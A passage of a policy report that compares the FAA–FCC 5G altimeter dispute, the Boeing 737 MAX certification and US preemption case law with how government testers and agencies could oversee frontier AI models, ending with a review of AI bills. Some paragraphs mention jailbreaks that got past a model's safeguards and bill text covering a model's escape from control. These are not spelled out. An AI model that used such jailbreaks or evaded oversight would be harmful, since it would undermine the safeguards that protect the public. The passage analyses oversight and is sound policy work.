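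NTIA stood between the FAA and the FCC, the two agencies that disagreed. In December 2020 the FAA and its parent department wrote to NTIA asking for the FCC to postpone the auction, but NTIA reportedly never passed the letter on. NTIA may have doubted RTCA's study, and it is entitled to weigh one federal user's complaint against other interests, but it could have forwarded the letter with its own criticism attached. The FCC would then have had to deal with a formal objection from the safety regulator before taking any money from bidders.

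GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2021) examined a dispute over weather forecasting, but its findings also fit the altimeter dispute very well. The agreement that guided the FCC and NTIA was almost 20 years old. It encouraged them to reach consensus, but they had no agreed process for when they couldn't. They also lacked procedures for designing interference studies, including for deciding which assumptions to accept.

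Neither the FCC nor the FAA had taken responsibility for the altimeters' filters. The GAO explained in 2024 that the FCC has generally regulated transmitters and set no requirements for private receivers. The FAA can set requirements for altimeters, but RTCA and its European counterpart did not start jointly updating the performance standards until December 2020, the month of the auction.

The FCC and NTIA signed a new agreement in August 2022 and promised to reassess it at least every four years. In November 2023 a White House memorandum created a council of agency heads. It also required NTIA to respond to a dispute by notifying the FCC, bringing in the heads of the agencies involved, and taking the matter higher in the administration if they can't agree. These rules should make an objection like the FAA's harder to overlook, but as the GAO describes them, they still don't settle whose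 technical finding prevails.

The GAO's recommendation on the design of American studies for international meetings was still open in 2026. Agreeing on assumptions would probably have helped more with altimeters than another high-level meeting. The agencies have at least begun to take measurements together. In October 2022, NTIA's laboratory published measurements of actual 5G emissions as part of a joint programme. *New Technical Report Describes Spectrum Measurements to Address EMC between Radar Altimeters* (Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, 2022) describes the programme.

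### The next part of the band

In July 2025 Congress ordered the FCC to auction at least another 100 MHz of spectrum between 3.98 and 4.2 GHz by July 2027. In *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026), the FCC chose to sell 160 MHz. Mobile networks will then be able to use frequencies up to 4.14 GHz, only 60 MHz below the band that altimeters use. Bidding should start on April 27, 2027, according to LexBlog's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Auction Framework, Seeks Comment on Bidding Procedures* (2026).

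This time the two agencies released their rules together, on July 24, 2026. The FAA requires every altimeter on aircraft flying in the 48 contiguous states to tolerate the new signals. Airlines must comply by December 30, 2030, and the new networks may start the next day. Most smaller operators have until October 31, 2034, and the FAA may restrict their flights in the meantime.

The refits will cost about $4.8 billion to $7.1 billion. Winning bidders will pay American aircraft owners rebates that the FCC expects to total $3.8 billion to $5.7 billion. Bidders can account for this cost in their offers. Companies in the earlier auction could have known of the warnings from the aviation sector, but the FCC had found the gap sufficient, and its rules included no such cost for them to plan for.

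The FCC also tightened the limit on the energy that towers, including those already in use, may emit in the altimeters' frequencies. The new limit on power fed to the antenna is 33 decibels lower, or about 1/2,000 of the old one, although companies may meet a limit on radiated power instead. Companies may not have to change much to comply. Alion had argued in 2020 that real emissions fall off naturally with distance in frequency. But by tightening the limit, the FCC partly granted the petition that the Aerospace Industries Association had filed six years earlier.

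Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Vote on Upper C-band Auction Rules in July* reported that the FAA said the new 5G signals would be limited to "levels the FAA has determined are safe for aviation". So the safety regulator's finding prevailed in practice, through negotiation. The argument about assumptions continues, and the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA, 2026) still wants compatibility studies to use worst-case conditions.

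The FAA's own cost analysis shows how much the earlier dispute had damaged the value of an FCC licence. It assumes that without the altimeter rule the new auction would attract no bids, because companies would remember what happened last time. This extreme assumption makes the rule look more valuable, but a company would still be foolish to pay full price for a clearance that another agency might undercut.

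### Two lawful decisions about one product

The FCC could license the networks and the FAA could restrict flights it considered unsafe, each without the other's permission. No rule made one agency's technical finding binding on the other. A frontier model that CAISI has tested is in a weaker position than the licensed networks were, because CAISI's view isn't a licence.

Earlier warning alone would not have prevented the conflict. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes' notice in June 2026, but the mobile industry had years. The FCC heard aviation's objections and found them unproven, but the FAA later reached its own conclusion. Before testing begins, a tester that wants its clearance to last should ask every agency that can restrict the product what evidence would satisfy it. CAISI and BIS could agree, for example, on whether a test should represent an ordinary criminal with a copied jailbreak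 or a foreign intelligence service with months to work. If BIS still disagreed with the result, it would have to explain what it had learned since.

Such an arrangement would also let the more cautious agency delay everyone else. The new 5G networks must wait more than three years after the auction while airlines replace their altimeters. AI developers could not wait that long, so BIS would need a short deadline for raising objections. After that, it could intervene only on new evidence or in an emergency.

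## The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the 5G dispute, in which the FAA doubted another agency's clearance, the Boeing 737 MAX case required the FAA to doubt its own. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software that had passed certification pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash and did not ground it until three days after the second.

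### Certification by Boeing's own staff

Before airlines can fly a new airplane model, the FAA must find that its design meets the safety rules. Federal law lets the agency delegate much of the checking. At Boeing, it delegates to an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a unit of Boeing employees who approve tests and analyses on the FAA's behalf. FAA engineers oversee the unit and decide which checks to do themselves.

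The FAA has said it delegates certification work to Boeing because it lacks money and staff, according to Gates, Miletich and colleagues of the Seattle Times. Delegation also makes technical sense, because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft far better than an outsider. But an employee who finds a serious problem delays their own employer's product. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) structure did not ensure that the employees doing this work were independent enough. It also found that the FAA's engineers struggled to balance their own certification work with overseeing Boeing's.

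### How MCAS passed

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

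In its safety assessment, Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS "major", two steps below the worst category, because it assumed pilots would notice and respond within three seconds. The rating allowed Boeing to rely on a single sensor and skip a more detailed analysis. The FAA eventually let Boeing employees acting on its behalf approve the assessment.

Boeing then made MCAS much more powerful by extending it to low speeds and raising the most it could move the tail at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it. Indonesian investigators found that, because of the lower rating, Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator or examined repeated activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

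Boeing itself told the FAA in a December 2018 presentation that it had finished its failure analysis before the design change and hadn't redone it, and that its hazard table still gave the old limits. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, reproduces these points. It also describes a simulator test from late 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA about it.

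Boeing submitted no certification documents on the increase in MCAS's power, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). FAA staff who took part in flight tests knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, Courthouse News reported. According to Gates's *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (2021), Boeing's briefings had also downplayed MCAS, and the FAA did not begin asking detailed questions until January 2019. Most pilots knew even less, because in March 2016 the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from their manual.

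Boeing reported no rule violations, an unfinished FAA review in February 2019 found none, and DOT OIG agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA's certificate accurately recorded that Boeing had completed the required steps, but it was poor evidence about MCAS because the key analysis described a weaker system than the one Boeing sold.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

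On November 7, 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to stop the tail from moving on its own. A draft had mentioned MCAS, but the FAA deleted the reference. In December its Seattle office estimated the remaining risk using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the basic formula:

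risk = expected number of faults × chance that a fault ends in disaster × severity

The FAA applied the formula to a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. It assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS misfired, and that a crash would kill everybody on board and a few people on the ground. Without a fix, the FAA expected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. If the formula's second term included only the pilots' failure rate, the FAA was expecting roughly 1,500 misfires.

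The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1 pilot in 100 would fail. At 1 in 10, the formula would have given 154 crashes. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that when he needed such a number for a different analysis, the pilots he consulted gave wildly different estimates, and he settled on 1 in 100.

Experience with the MAX already suggested that more than 1 crew in 100 would fail to handle the fault. The day before the Lion Air crash, another of the airline's crews had faced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely with the help of a third pilot. Of the two crews known to have met the fault, one had therefore crashed. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one crash in two encounters would be about 2%. Two crews are a tiny sample, and the FAA could hope that its directive had improved the odds, but it had little reason to be so confident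 that crews would cope.

The FAA's guidelines call for corrective action when the expected number of crashes over a fleet's remaining life exceeds 0.02. The expected number for the MAX was 770 times that. But the guidelines set no threshold for grounding an aircraft, which only the FAA's administrator can do. The National Academies agreed that the guidelines shouldn't set one.

The estimate was also less alarming in the short term than it sounds. The House staff described it as a crash every two years, which is right as an average, but in December 2018 most of those 4,800 aircraft didn't exist yet. Spread evenly over the fleet's life, 15.4 crashes come to one for every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months would accumulate some 230 years, for a 2.5% chance of a crash. That works out at nearly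 five expected deaths, somewhat above the three that the guidelines allow while a fix is under way. (This is a rough calculation, and the FAA's own figures for those months may have differed.)

An official who believed the 1 in 100 figure could therefore have thought the wait uncomfortable but tolerable. However, another crash happened by March 10, and the chance of that was only about 1% on the same assumptions.

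The FAA later gave several reasons for not grounding the MAX that winter. Stephen Dickson, who became its administrator after both crashes, testified that the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). He also told the House committee that the FAA hadn't known the root cause. He undercut this claim in his written answers, where he acknowledged that the FAA had known MCAS was acting on false sensor data and had already decided to require a redesign.

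Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told committee staff that MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the missing risk assessment had not seriously concerned him, because the cockpit design relied on pilots to intervene. He wasn't familiar with the details of the December estimate, and the committee never established which senior officials had seen it. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the crashes.

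Congress later ordered an outside review of TARAM. The National Academies found that the method compared a single number with a threshold and gave no range of uncertainty. They also found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. The FAA refused to discuss its MAX estimate with the reviewers, even though that estimate had prompted the review.

### Three days in March 2019

The FAA said on March 11, the day after the second crash, that it had no data from which to draw conclusions. By the next day China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and others had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, said its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and that no other authority had given it data that would justify action.

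On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed Bahrami the two flight paths laid over each other. It also reported that wreckage showed the Ethiopian aircraft's flaps had been retracted, the position in which MCAS operates. Bahrami told Elwell that they needed to ground the fleet, and the FAA did so at 3 p.m.

An AP story carried by KION reported that individual FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the plane sooner because the crashes looked alike. One engineer's preliminary estimate suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. On the December assumptions, the chance would have been about 0.7%. But the engineer never finished the document, and managers never reviewed it.

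Wallace, writing for CNN, described the FAA as overriding its engineers, though he also reported competing data suggesting the crashes were unrelated. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* describes the agency as waiting for better data. Both descriptions are fair, because officials knew of the engineers' advice and chose to wait.

The three-day wait was probably a smaller mistake than the December decision, which exposed passengers for three months. At the engineer's rate, three more days of flying carried about a 1.4% chance of a crash for the whole world fleet, and about 0.3% for the 74 aircraft that American airlines flew. The foreign authorities still had the better policy in March, because they could have lifted a grounding within days if the crashes had proved unrelated.

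### An investigator that can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and is independent of the FAA. It doesn't certify aircraft, so it has no approval of its own to defend. But it can only make recommendations, so it can't ground an aircraft or order a redesign.

Federal law requires the Transportation Department, in practice the FAA, to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The FAA must state whether it will adopt the recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse, and must give reasons if it refuses. The NTSB publishes its recommendations and its assessment of the FAA's response. CAISI has neither a legal guarantee of a response nor a comparable public record.

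Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the two crashes, and the NTSB took part. In September 2019, the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations about how manufacturers predict pilots' reactions. It pointed out that Boeing had not considered how a pilot would cope with MCAS while several other alarms were going off. The NTSB was directly challenging the reasoning behind the "major" rating, but it did so six months after the grounding.

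A prompt answer to a recommendation also doesn't mean the problem will be fixed quickly. In 2023, bird strikes on two MAX aircraft set off a safety device in the engine, and smoke entered the cockpit or cabin. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in June 2025. The Transportation Department's inspector general has also urged the FAA to act, warning that pilots remain "vulnerable" to the same problem, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

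### The 2020 law and the door plug

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, signed in December 2020, kept delegation but tightened it with rules that closely address what went wrong with MCAS. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical new design feature, it must now check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. It must also approve the employees who do delegated work, and supervisors who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command.

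A government test is worth little more than the manufacturer's own if the manufacturer can coach the people taking it. While the FAA was recertifying the MAX, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure, according to an investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee.

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 after takeoff, but nobody died. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing because workers had removed the panel at the factory and hadn't put the bolts back. The design was sound, so a law mainly about approving designs could do little to prevent the fault. DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged the FAA's processes for catching such faults "not effective".

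This time the FAA grounded the affected aircraft within a day. It had certified the 737-9 too, so an agency can act quickly against a product it has cleared. The hole in the fuselage was harder to dispute than a software fault, airlines could inspect the bolts quickly, and officials remembered the 2019 grounding. The FAA also capped MAX production at 38 a month. Its administrator, Mike Whitaker, said it was "time to re-examine the delegation of authority", and the FAA considered having an independent third party oversee Boeing's inspections and quality system.

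In February 2024, a panel required by the 2020 law made 53 recommendations about delegation, 44 of them to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The FAA accepted them all.

The FAA has since given much of Boeing's authority back. Airworthiness certificates confirm that each finished aircraft matches the approved design, and the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue them for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. It partly restored that power in September 2025, arguing that its inspectors could then spend more time watching production. In July 2026 it extended the power to all new MAX and 787 aircraft, according to *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026). *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the decision followed an eight-month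 safety review.

The FAA raised the production cap to 42 a month in October 2025. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that Boeing cleared a regulatory hurdle for a new 737 assembly line in November 2026, but still needed to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the line and speed up production.

The FAA has kept more control over designs. It certified the largest version, the MAX 10, in October 2026, after years of delay. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Under a 2022 law, airlines have three years from that approval to fit a better check on the sensor readings that misled MCAS.

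### How far the comparison with AI goes

A test of an aircraft or an AI model deserves less weight if it relies on the maker's evidence. The FAA's engineers were judging MCAS from an old description. Many of the reassuring tests of Fable 5 were run on Opus 4.8 with similar filters, so they have a milder form of the same weakness. AISI had better evidence than the FAA because its own staff attacked the launch version of the safeguards.

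It is harder to prove that the FAA was slow because it had certified the MAX, since it also lacked flight data, trusted pilots too much and knew that a grounding would be very expensive. But its officials kept defending the assumptions behind its approval, and in February 2019 they still described the Lion Air crash to Congress as a "one-off". Foreign authorities had relied on the FAA's work, so they had less of their own to defend. The EU's AI Office, which both tests and enforces, could also start defending its earlier judgments, although it has fewer decisions to reverse because it doesn't approve models before they go on sale.

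BIS had not approved Fable 5, so it had no earlier decision to defend. It made nearly the opposite choice, acting within about a day of Amazon's warning and publishing no evidence. Separating the enforcer from the tester may remove the enforcer's reluctance to act, but it doesn't ensure that the enforcer looks at the tests.

The FAA's arithmetic works poorly for jailbreaks. A sensor fails at a fairly steady rate regardless of who knows about the problem, so years of safe flying are evidence of safety. But a jailbreak can go unused for a year and then spread to thousands of people in an afternoon. Crashes are also obvious, whereas a developer may never learn that its model helped with an attack. AI evaluators will rarely get evidence as clear as the two matching flight paths that Boeing showed Bahrami.

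Withdrawing a model also reduces the danger less if other models offer the same help. Grounding the MAX removed the danger from MCAS completely, since no other airliner had the same fault. But models are much faster to repair than airliners. Anthropic had a new filter working in under three weeks, while the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months.

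## When an approval protects the maker from later action

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX although it had certified the aircraft, so an approval doesn't guarantee that a product stays in use. But an approval may still protect the maker from lawsuits. Americans who are injured by a product usually sue under state law, and a jury decides whether the maker was careless or should have warned them. The maker may argue that federal law overrides ("preempts") the claim because a federal agency had already examined and accepted the product. If the judge agrees, the claim fails, however good the evidence. Supreme Court rulings on medical devices, drugs and pesticides set out when this happens.

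### Twenty hours or 1,200

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. For the riskiest new devices, the FDA is supposed to review the design, label and manufacturing and weigh the likely benefits against the risks. It spent an average of about 1,200 hours on each review. But a maker could avoid a full review by showing that its device was "substantially equivalent" to one already exempt from it, a claim the FDA reviewed in about 20 hours. In 2005 the agency let 3,148 devices onto the market through this shorter review and approved 32 after a full one.

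Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor suspected the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue Medtronic, the maker, because the FDA had never formally reviewed whether the lead was safe. In 1982 the FDA had found only that it was equivalent to older leads, so if those were dangerous, the new one might be too. The agency had warned Medtronic in its letter that it would be misleading to suggest the device had official approval.

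Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his artery. His doctor had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. The FDA had fully approved the device, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), eight of the nine justices ruled for Medtronic. The FDA had found the design and label reasonably safe, and Medtronic couldn't make changes that affected safety without the agency's permission. A jury that demanded a safer but less effective catheter would have upset the agency's balance between safety and effectiveness. The majority added that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device helped. A state may still award damages when a maker has broken the FDA's rules.

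What the FDA checked matters more than how many hours it spent. Even if it had spent 1,200 hours comparing Lohr's lead with older ones, it would not have established that the lead was safe.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Riegel*, argued that Congress had passed the law because defective devices were hurting people, so it probably did not mean to take away their right to compensation. She quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who had written that even the most thorough review may miss a problem. A law-school case note, *Bright Line Ruling in Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, likewise objects that patients now bear the harm from the FDA's mistakes. This is a serious drawback of the ruling, because those patients had no part in the review.

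### Drugs, where approval sets a minimum

The law on drug approval has no clause like the one for devices. A drug maker therefore has to show that it couldn't have obeyed both state and federal law, which is much harder.

Diana Levine lost her arm to gangrene after a physician's assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, directly into her vein. A slow drip would have been safer. The FDA had approved the drug's label in 1955 and later approved changes to it, but a Vermont jury found the warning inadequate. The Supreme Court upheld the jury's award in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), holding that a drug's maker is responsible for its label at all times. FDA rules let a maker strengthen a warning based on new information before the agency approves the change, and there was no evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning here. Neither the FDA nor Wyeth, the maker, had paid much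 attention to the choice between an injection and a drip.

The Court explained in *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019) what would count as a rejection. More than 500 people had suffered an unusual kind of thigh fracture while taking Fosamax, a drug for weak bones. Merck pointed out that the FDA had refused its 2008 request to warn of "stress fractures." But the FDA had questioned whether that was the right description of the injuries and had invited Merck to apply again. Merck withdrew the application instead. In 2011 the FDA ordered a warning that named the fractures correctly.

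The justices held that a maker in this position must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the maker it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the maker has shown this. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Merck had met the standard. Their rule gives makers a good reason to be candid, because a company that withholds an alarming study can't later claim that the regulator would have ignored it.

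### The Roundup ruling

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves pesticide labels, had repeatedly concluded since 1991 that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer. It did not change its view after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen.

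In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the Supreme Court threw out Durnell's claim by seven votes to two, under a clause in pesticide law much like the one for devices. The majority reasoned that the EPA had approved a label without a cancer warning and that Monsanto had to use that label until the agency approved or required another. Monsanto relied not only on the approval but also on the EPA's specific consideration of whether glyphosate needed a cancer warning. The majority contrasted this with an earlier case about a pesticide that had damaged crops. The EPA hadn't reviewed whether that product worked, so its approval didn't block the farmers' claims.

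Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reported that the ruling blocked thousands of state lawsuits. The law firm Dechert says the Court's reasoning also applies to products regulated under similar statutes, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, would have given the EPA's approval less weight. The pesticide law treats registration as "prima facie evidence" that a label complies, meaning evidence that counts until somebody rebuts it. The same provision says that registration is no defence to an offence under the law. The majority relied on the government's assurance that the EPA doesn't bring cases over labels it has approved, but Jackson cited one against Monsanto itself. In 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that didn't warn of leaks, and by September 2000 it had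 penalised the company for selling the product without an adequate label.

Jackson also argued that Monsanto could have added a cancer warning without prior approval, since the EPA had let manufacturers do so at least six times. The majority thought the rules required approval for any cancer warning. If Jackson was right about this, holding Monsanto liable is much less unfair.

### Approval and later withdrawal

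None of these rulings stops a federal agency from withdrawing or suspending its own approval. The FDA must withdraw its approval if it finds a device unsafe under the conditions on its label. The EPA can cancel a pesticide's registration, and can suspend it immediately to prevent an imminent hazard. A state can ban a pesticide, but it can't rewrite the label.

Even the strongest protection in these cases would not have kept Fable 5 online in June 2026. Riegel and Durnell lost because they relied on state law, whereas the Commerce Department acted under federal law. As the altimeter dispute showed, a licence from one federal agency doesn't prevent another from intervening.

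It makes sense to treat lawsuits and withdrawals differently. A withdrawal protects people from future harm, so the agency should be able to use the latest evidence. A fine or damages award is based on what the maker has already done, and it is unfair to judge those actions by evidence nobody had at the time. The majority in *Durnell* made a similar point about penalising a company for using a label that the government had required.

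### When a model test should protect a developer

The cases suggest four conditions for protecting a developer from lawsuits and fines. The right-hand column adapts them to AI models.

| Condition | Where it comes from | What it would require for a model |
|---|---|---|
| A deep review | *Lohr* and *Riegel* | Testers attack the safeguards themselves, instead of checking that the model resembles an earlier one |
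| Full disclosure | *Albrecht* | The developer hands over the jailbreaks it knows of and its own unfavourable results |
| A decision on the exact question | *Albrecht* and *Durnell* | The testers name the version and the kind of misuse, so a good result on hacking gives no protection over chemistry |
| No important new evidence | *Wyeth*, in part | Protection ends if the developer learns of a serious jailbreak and doesn't fix it in a reasonable time |

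The last condition goes further than the law on devices and pesticides. Under those laws, new evidence revives a lawsuit only if the agency acts on it. The majority in *Durnell* accepted this because the EPA has many ways to keep up with new evidence. Manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, the EPA must review each registration every 15 years, and anyone can petition for a change and go to court if the agency refuses. CAISI has no comparable duties or powers. A developer with permanent protection could therefore keep selling a model long after its test had become useless.

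A voluntary test by CAISI probably gives a developer no such protection today. *Albrecht* limits preemption to actions that an agency takes under authority from Congress, but CAISI tests models by agreement and has no power to approve them. The developer could also install a better filter the day after a test without breaking any promise to CAISI, so it could comply with a state law that required one, much as Wyeth could have strengthened its warning. The developer could still offer the test as evidence that it had been careful, which might well impress a jury.

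Suppose that on June 10, 2026, an attacker had used Amazon's rewording to get Fable 5's help with an attack on a hospital, and the hospital had sued Anthropic. Anthropic would have a good defense on disclosure, because it had published AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak the day before. Its defense would be weaker on whether the government had tested for this particular weakness, because there is no public sign that any government tester had tried that rewording before the release. AISI's test was also unfinished. Anthropic would have a decent argument that it had been careful, but a poor one that the government had already settled the matter. If the attack had come after Amazon's warning, the hospital could also ask what Anthropic did once it knew.

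### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The main reason to offer one to developers is to encourage them to submit models for testing, which is voluntary. Submitting a model takes time, requires sharing secrets, and may create a record of weaknesses that lawyers could later use against the developer in court.

Protection could also improve the tests. If it covered only what the developer had disclosed, the developer's lawyers would want CAISI to see every known jailbreak, whereas now they might prefer to share as little as possible. Expert testers can also compare one model's safeguards with another's better than a jury can.

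### The case against

The more protection a pass gives, the harder developers will push for an easy test. CAISI would struggle to resist because it depends on their goodwill. A developer could also wait to submit a model until it was confident the model would pass. And an agency that has granted protection may be slow to admit a mistake, as the FAA was with the 737 MAX.

Protection can also remove the reason to make a model safer than the test requires. Suppose a better filter would cost $30 million and reduce the damages a developer expects to pay by $50 million (these figures are made up). Without a safe harbour, the filter is worth buying. With complete immunity, it saves the developer nothing, and the people harmed bear the $50 million. Even a rule that blocked only half of the claims would cut the saving to $25 million, which is less than the filter costs. The developer might still buy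 the filter to protect its reputation, but it would have much less reason to.

Lawsuits also bring out information. Jackson, drawing on an earlier Supreme Court decision, argued that they push manufacturers to keep looking for injuries their products cause. This matters at least as much for AI, because a developer may be the only one with records of how an attacker used its model.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority in *Durnell*, raised a different worry in a separate opinion. He wrote that strict approval rules often favour large established companies, which can afford the studies. A safe harbour for tested models could also favour large companies if CAISI had time to test models from only five or six developers. The rest, even those with less dangerous models, would face lawsuits that their biggest competitors could avoid.

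A weaker form of protection would keep most of the benefits. A court could presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model passed a test that met the four conditions, and let the injured person rebut this with evidence. That is close to how Jackson read the pesticide law. The presumption would still discourage some spending on safety, as the filter example shows, so it should lapse when a developer ignores a weakness it knows about. A developer that hid results from the testers should get no protection.

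### Proposals from 2025

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish technical documentation about their models. The bill doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model, so it would fail the first condition.

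California's SB 813, also from 2025, proposed letting private organisations designated by the state's attorney general certify AI models. Certification would give developers some protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The scheme could supply many more testers than CAISI has. But if several organisations competed for customers, a developer could look for the most lenient one, and the attorney general would have to notice that this was happening.

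(Federal bills that override state AI laws can go further than either, because they may remove a state's rules whether or not anyone has tested the model.)

Texas chose a narrower rule in its 2025 AI law, which gives a company a defence against the state's penalties if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. The company benefits from finding a problem, so it has less reason to want a lenient tester.

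## Bills and proposals for tying tests to intervention

A safe harbour rewards a developer for a good test result, but Congress is also considering what should follow a bad one. It had passed no law on the subject by early December 2026. The proposals differ mainly over who could take a model offline and how much they would have to prove first.

The table compares four federal proposals with the laws of California and New York. The FRONTIER Act is the main frontier AI bill before Congress. Anthropic privately circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. OpenAI wrote the fourth proposal, a "blueprint" from June 2026.

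| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | OpenAI's blueprint | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verifiers with a Commerce Department licence | Private evaluators that register with Commerce | The Energy Department | CAISI | The developer |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Nobody over a bad result, but a developer that refuses testing may not release | Nobody | Nobody, but the state attorney general can seek fines |
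| Standard of proof | A preliminary, then a written, finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A judge's own finding of imminent catastrophic risk | None for test results | None | Proof in court that the developer broke the law |
| Deadline and default | A first order lapses after at most 45 days | The model stays up until the judge acts | No deadline for testing | If CAISI is late, the developer may release | No test to wait for |
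| Appeal | A departmental hearing, then the courts after a final order | From the judge to a higher court | No special procedure | No order to appeal | Through the ordinary courts |
| New evidence after release | The verifier must report within 7 days if it overturns a finding | Evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment | The department can ask for more material | Later versions may need a new test | Serious incidents only, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |

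### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a private verifier. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, and the bill gives CAISI no role. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Trahan had backed an earlier draft because of Mythos's hacking abilities, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

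The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines "acceptable" as the model's expected benefits outweighing that risk. The verifier, a private company, would therefore judge how much danger the public should tolerate, the kind of question that drug law leaves to the enforcer.

If the report finds problems, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the report. A bad report doesn't force the developer to take the model offline. The bill itself also doesn't require the developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations, although the Under Secretary could write rules that do.

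If the verifier concludes from new evidence that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. If it concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberweapon, a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

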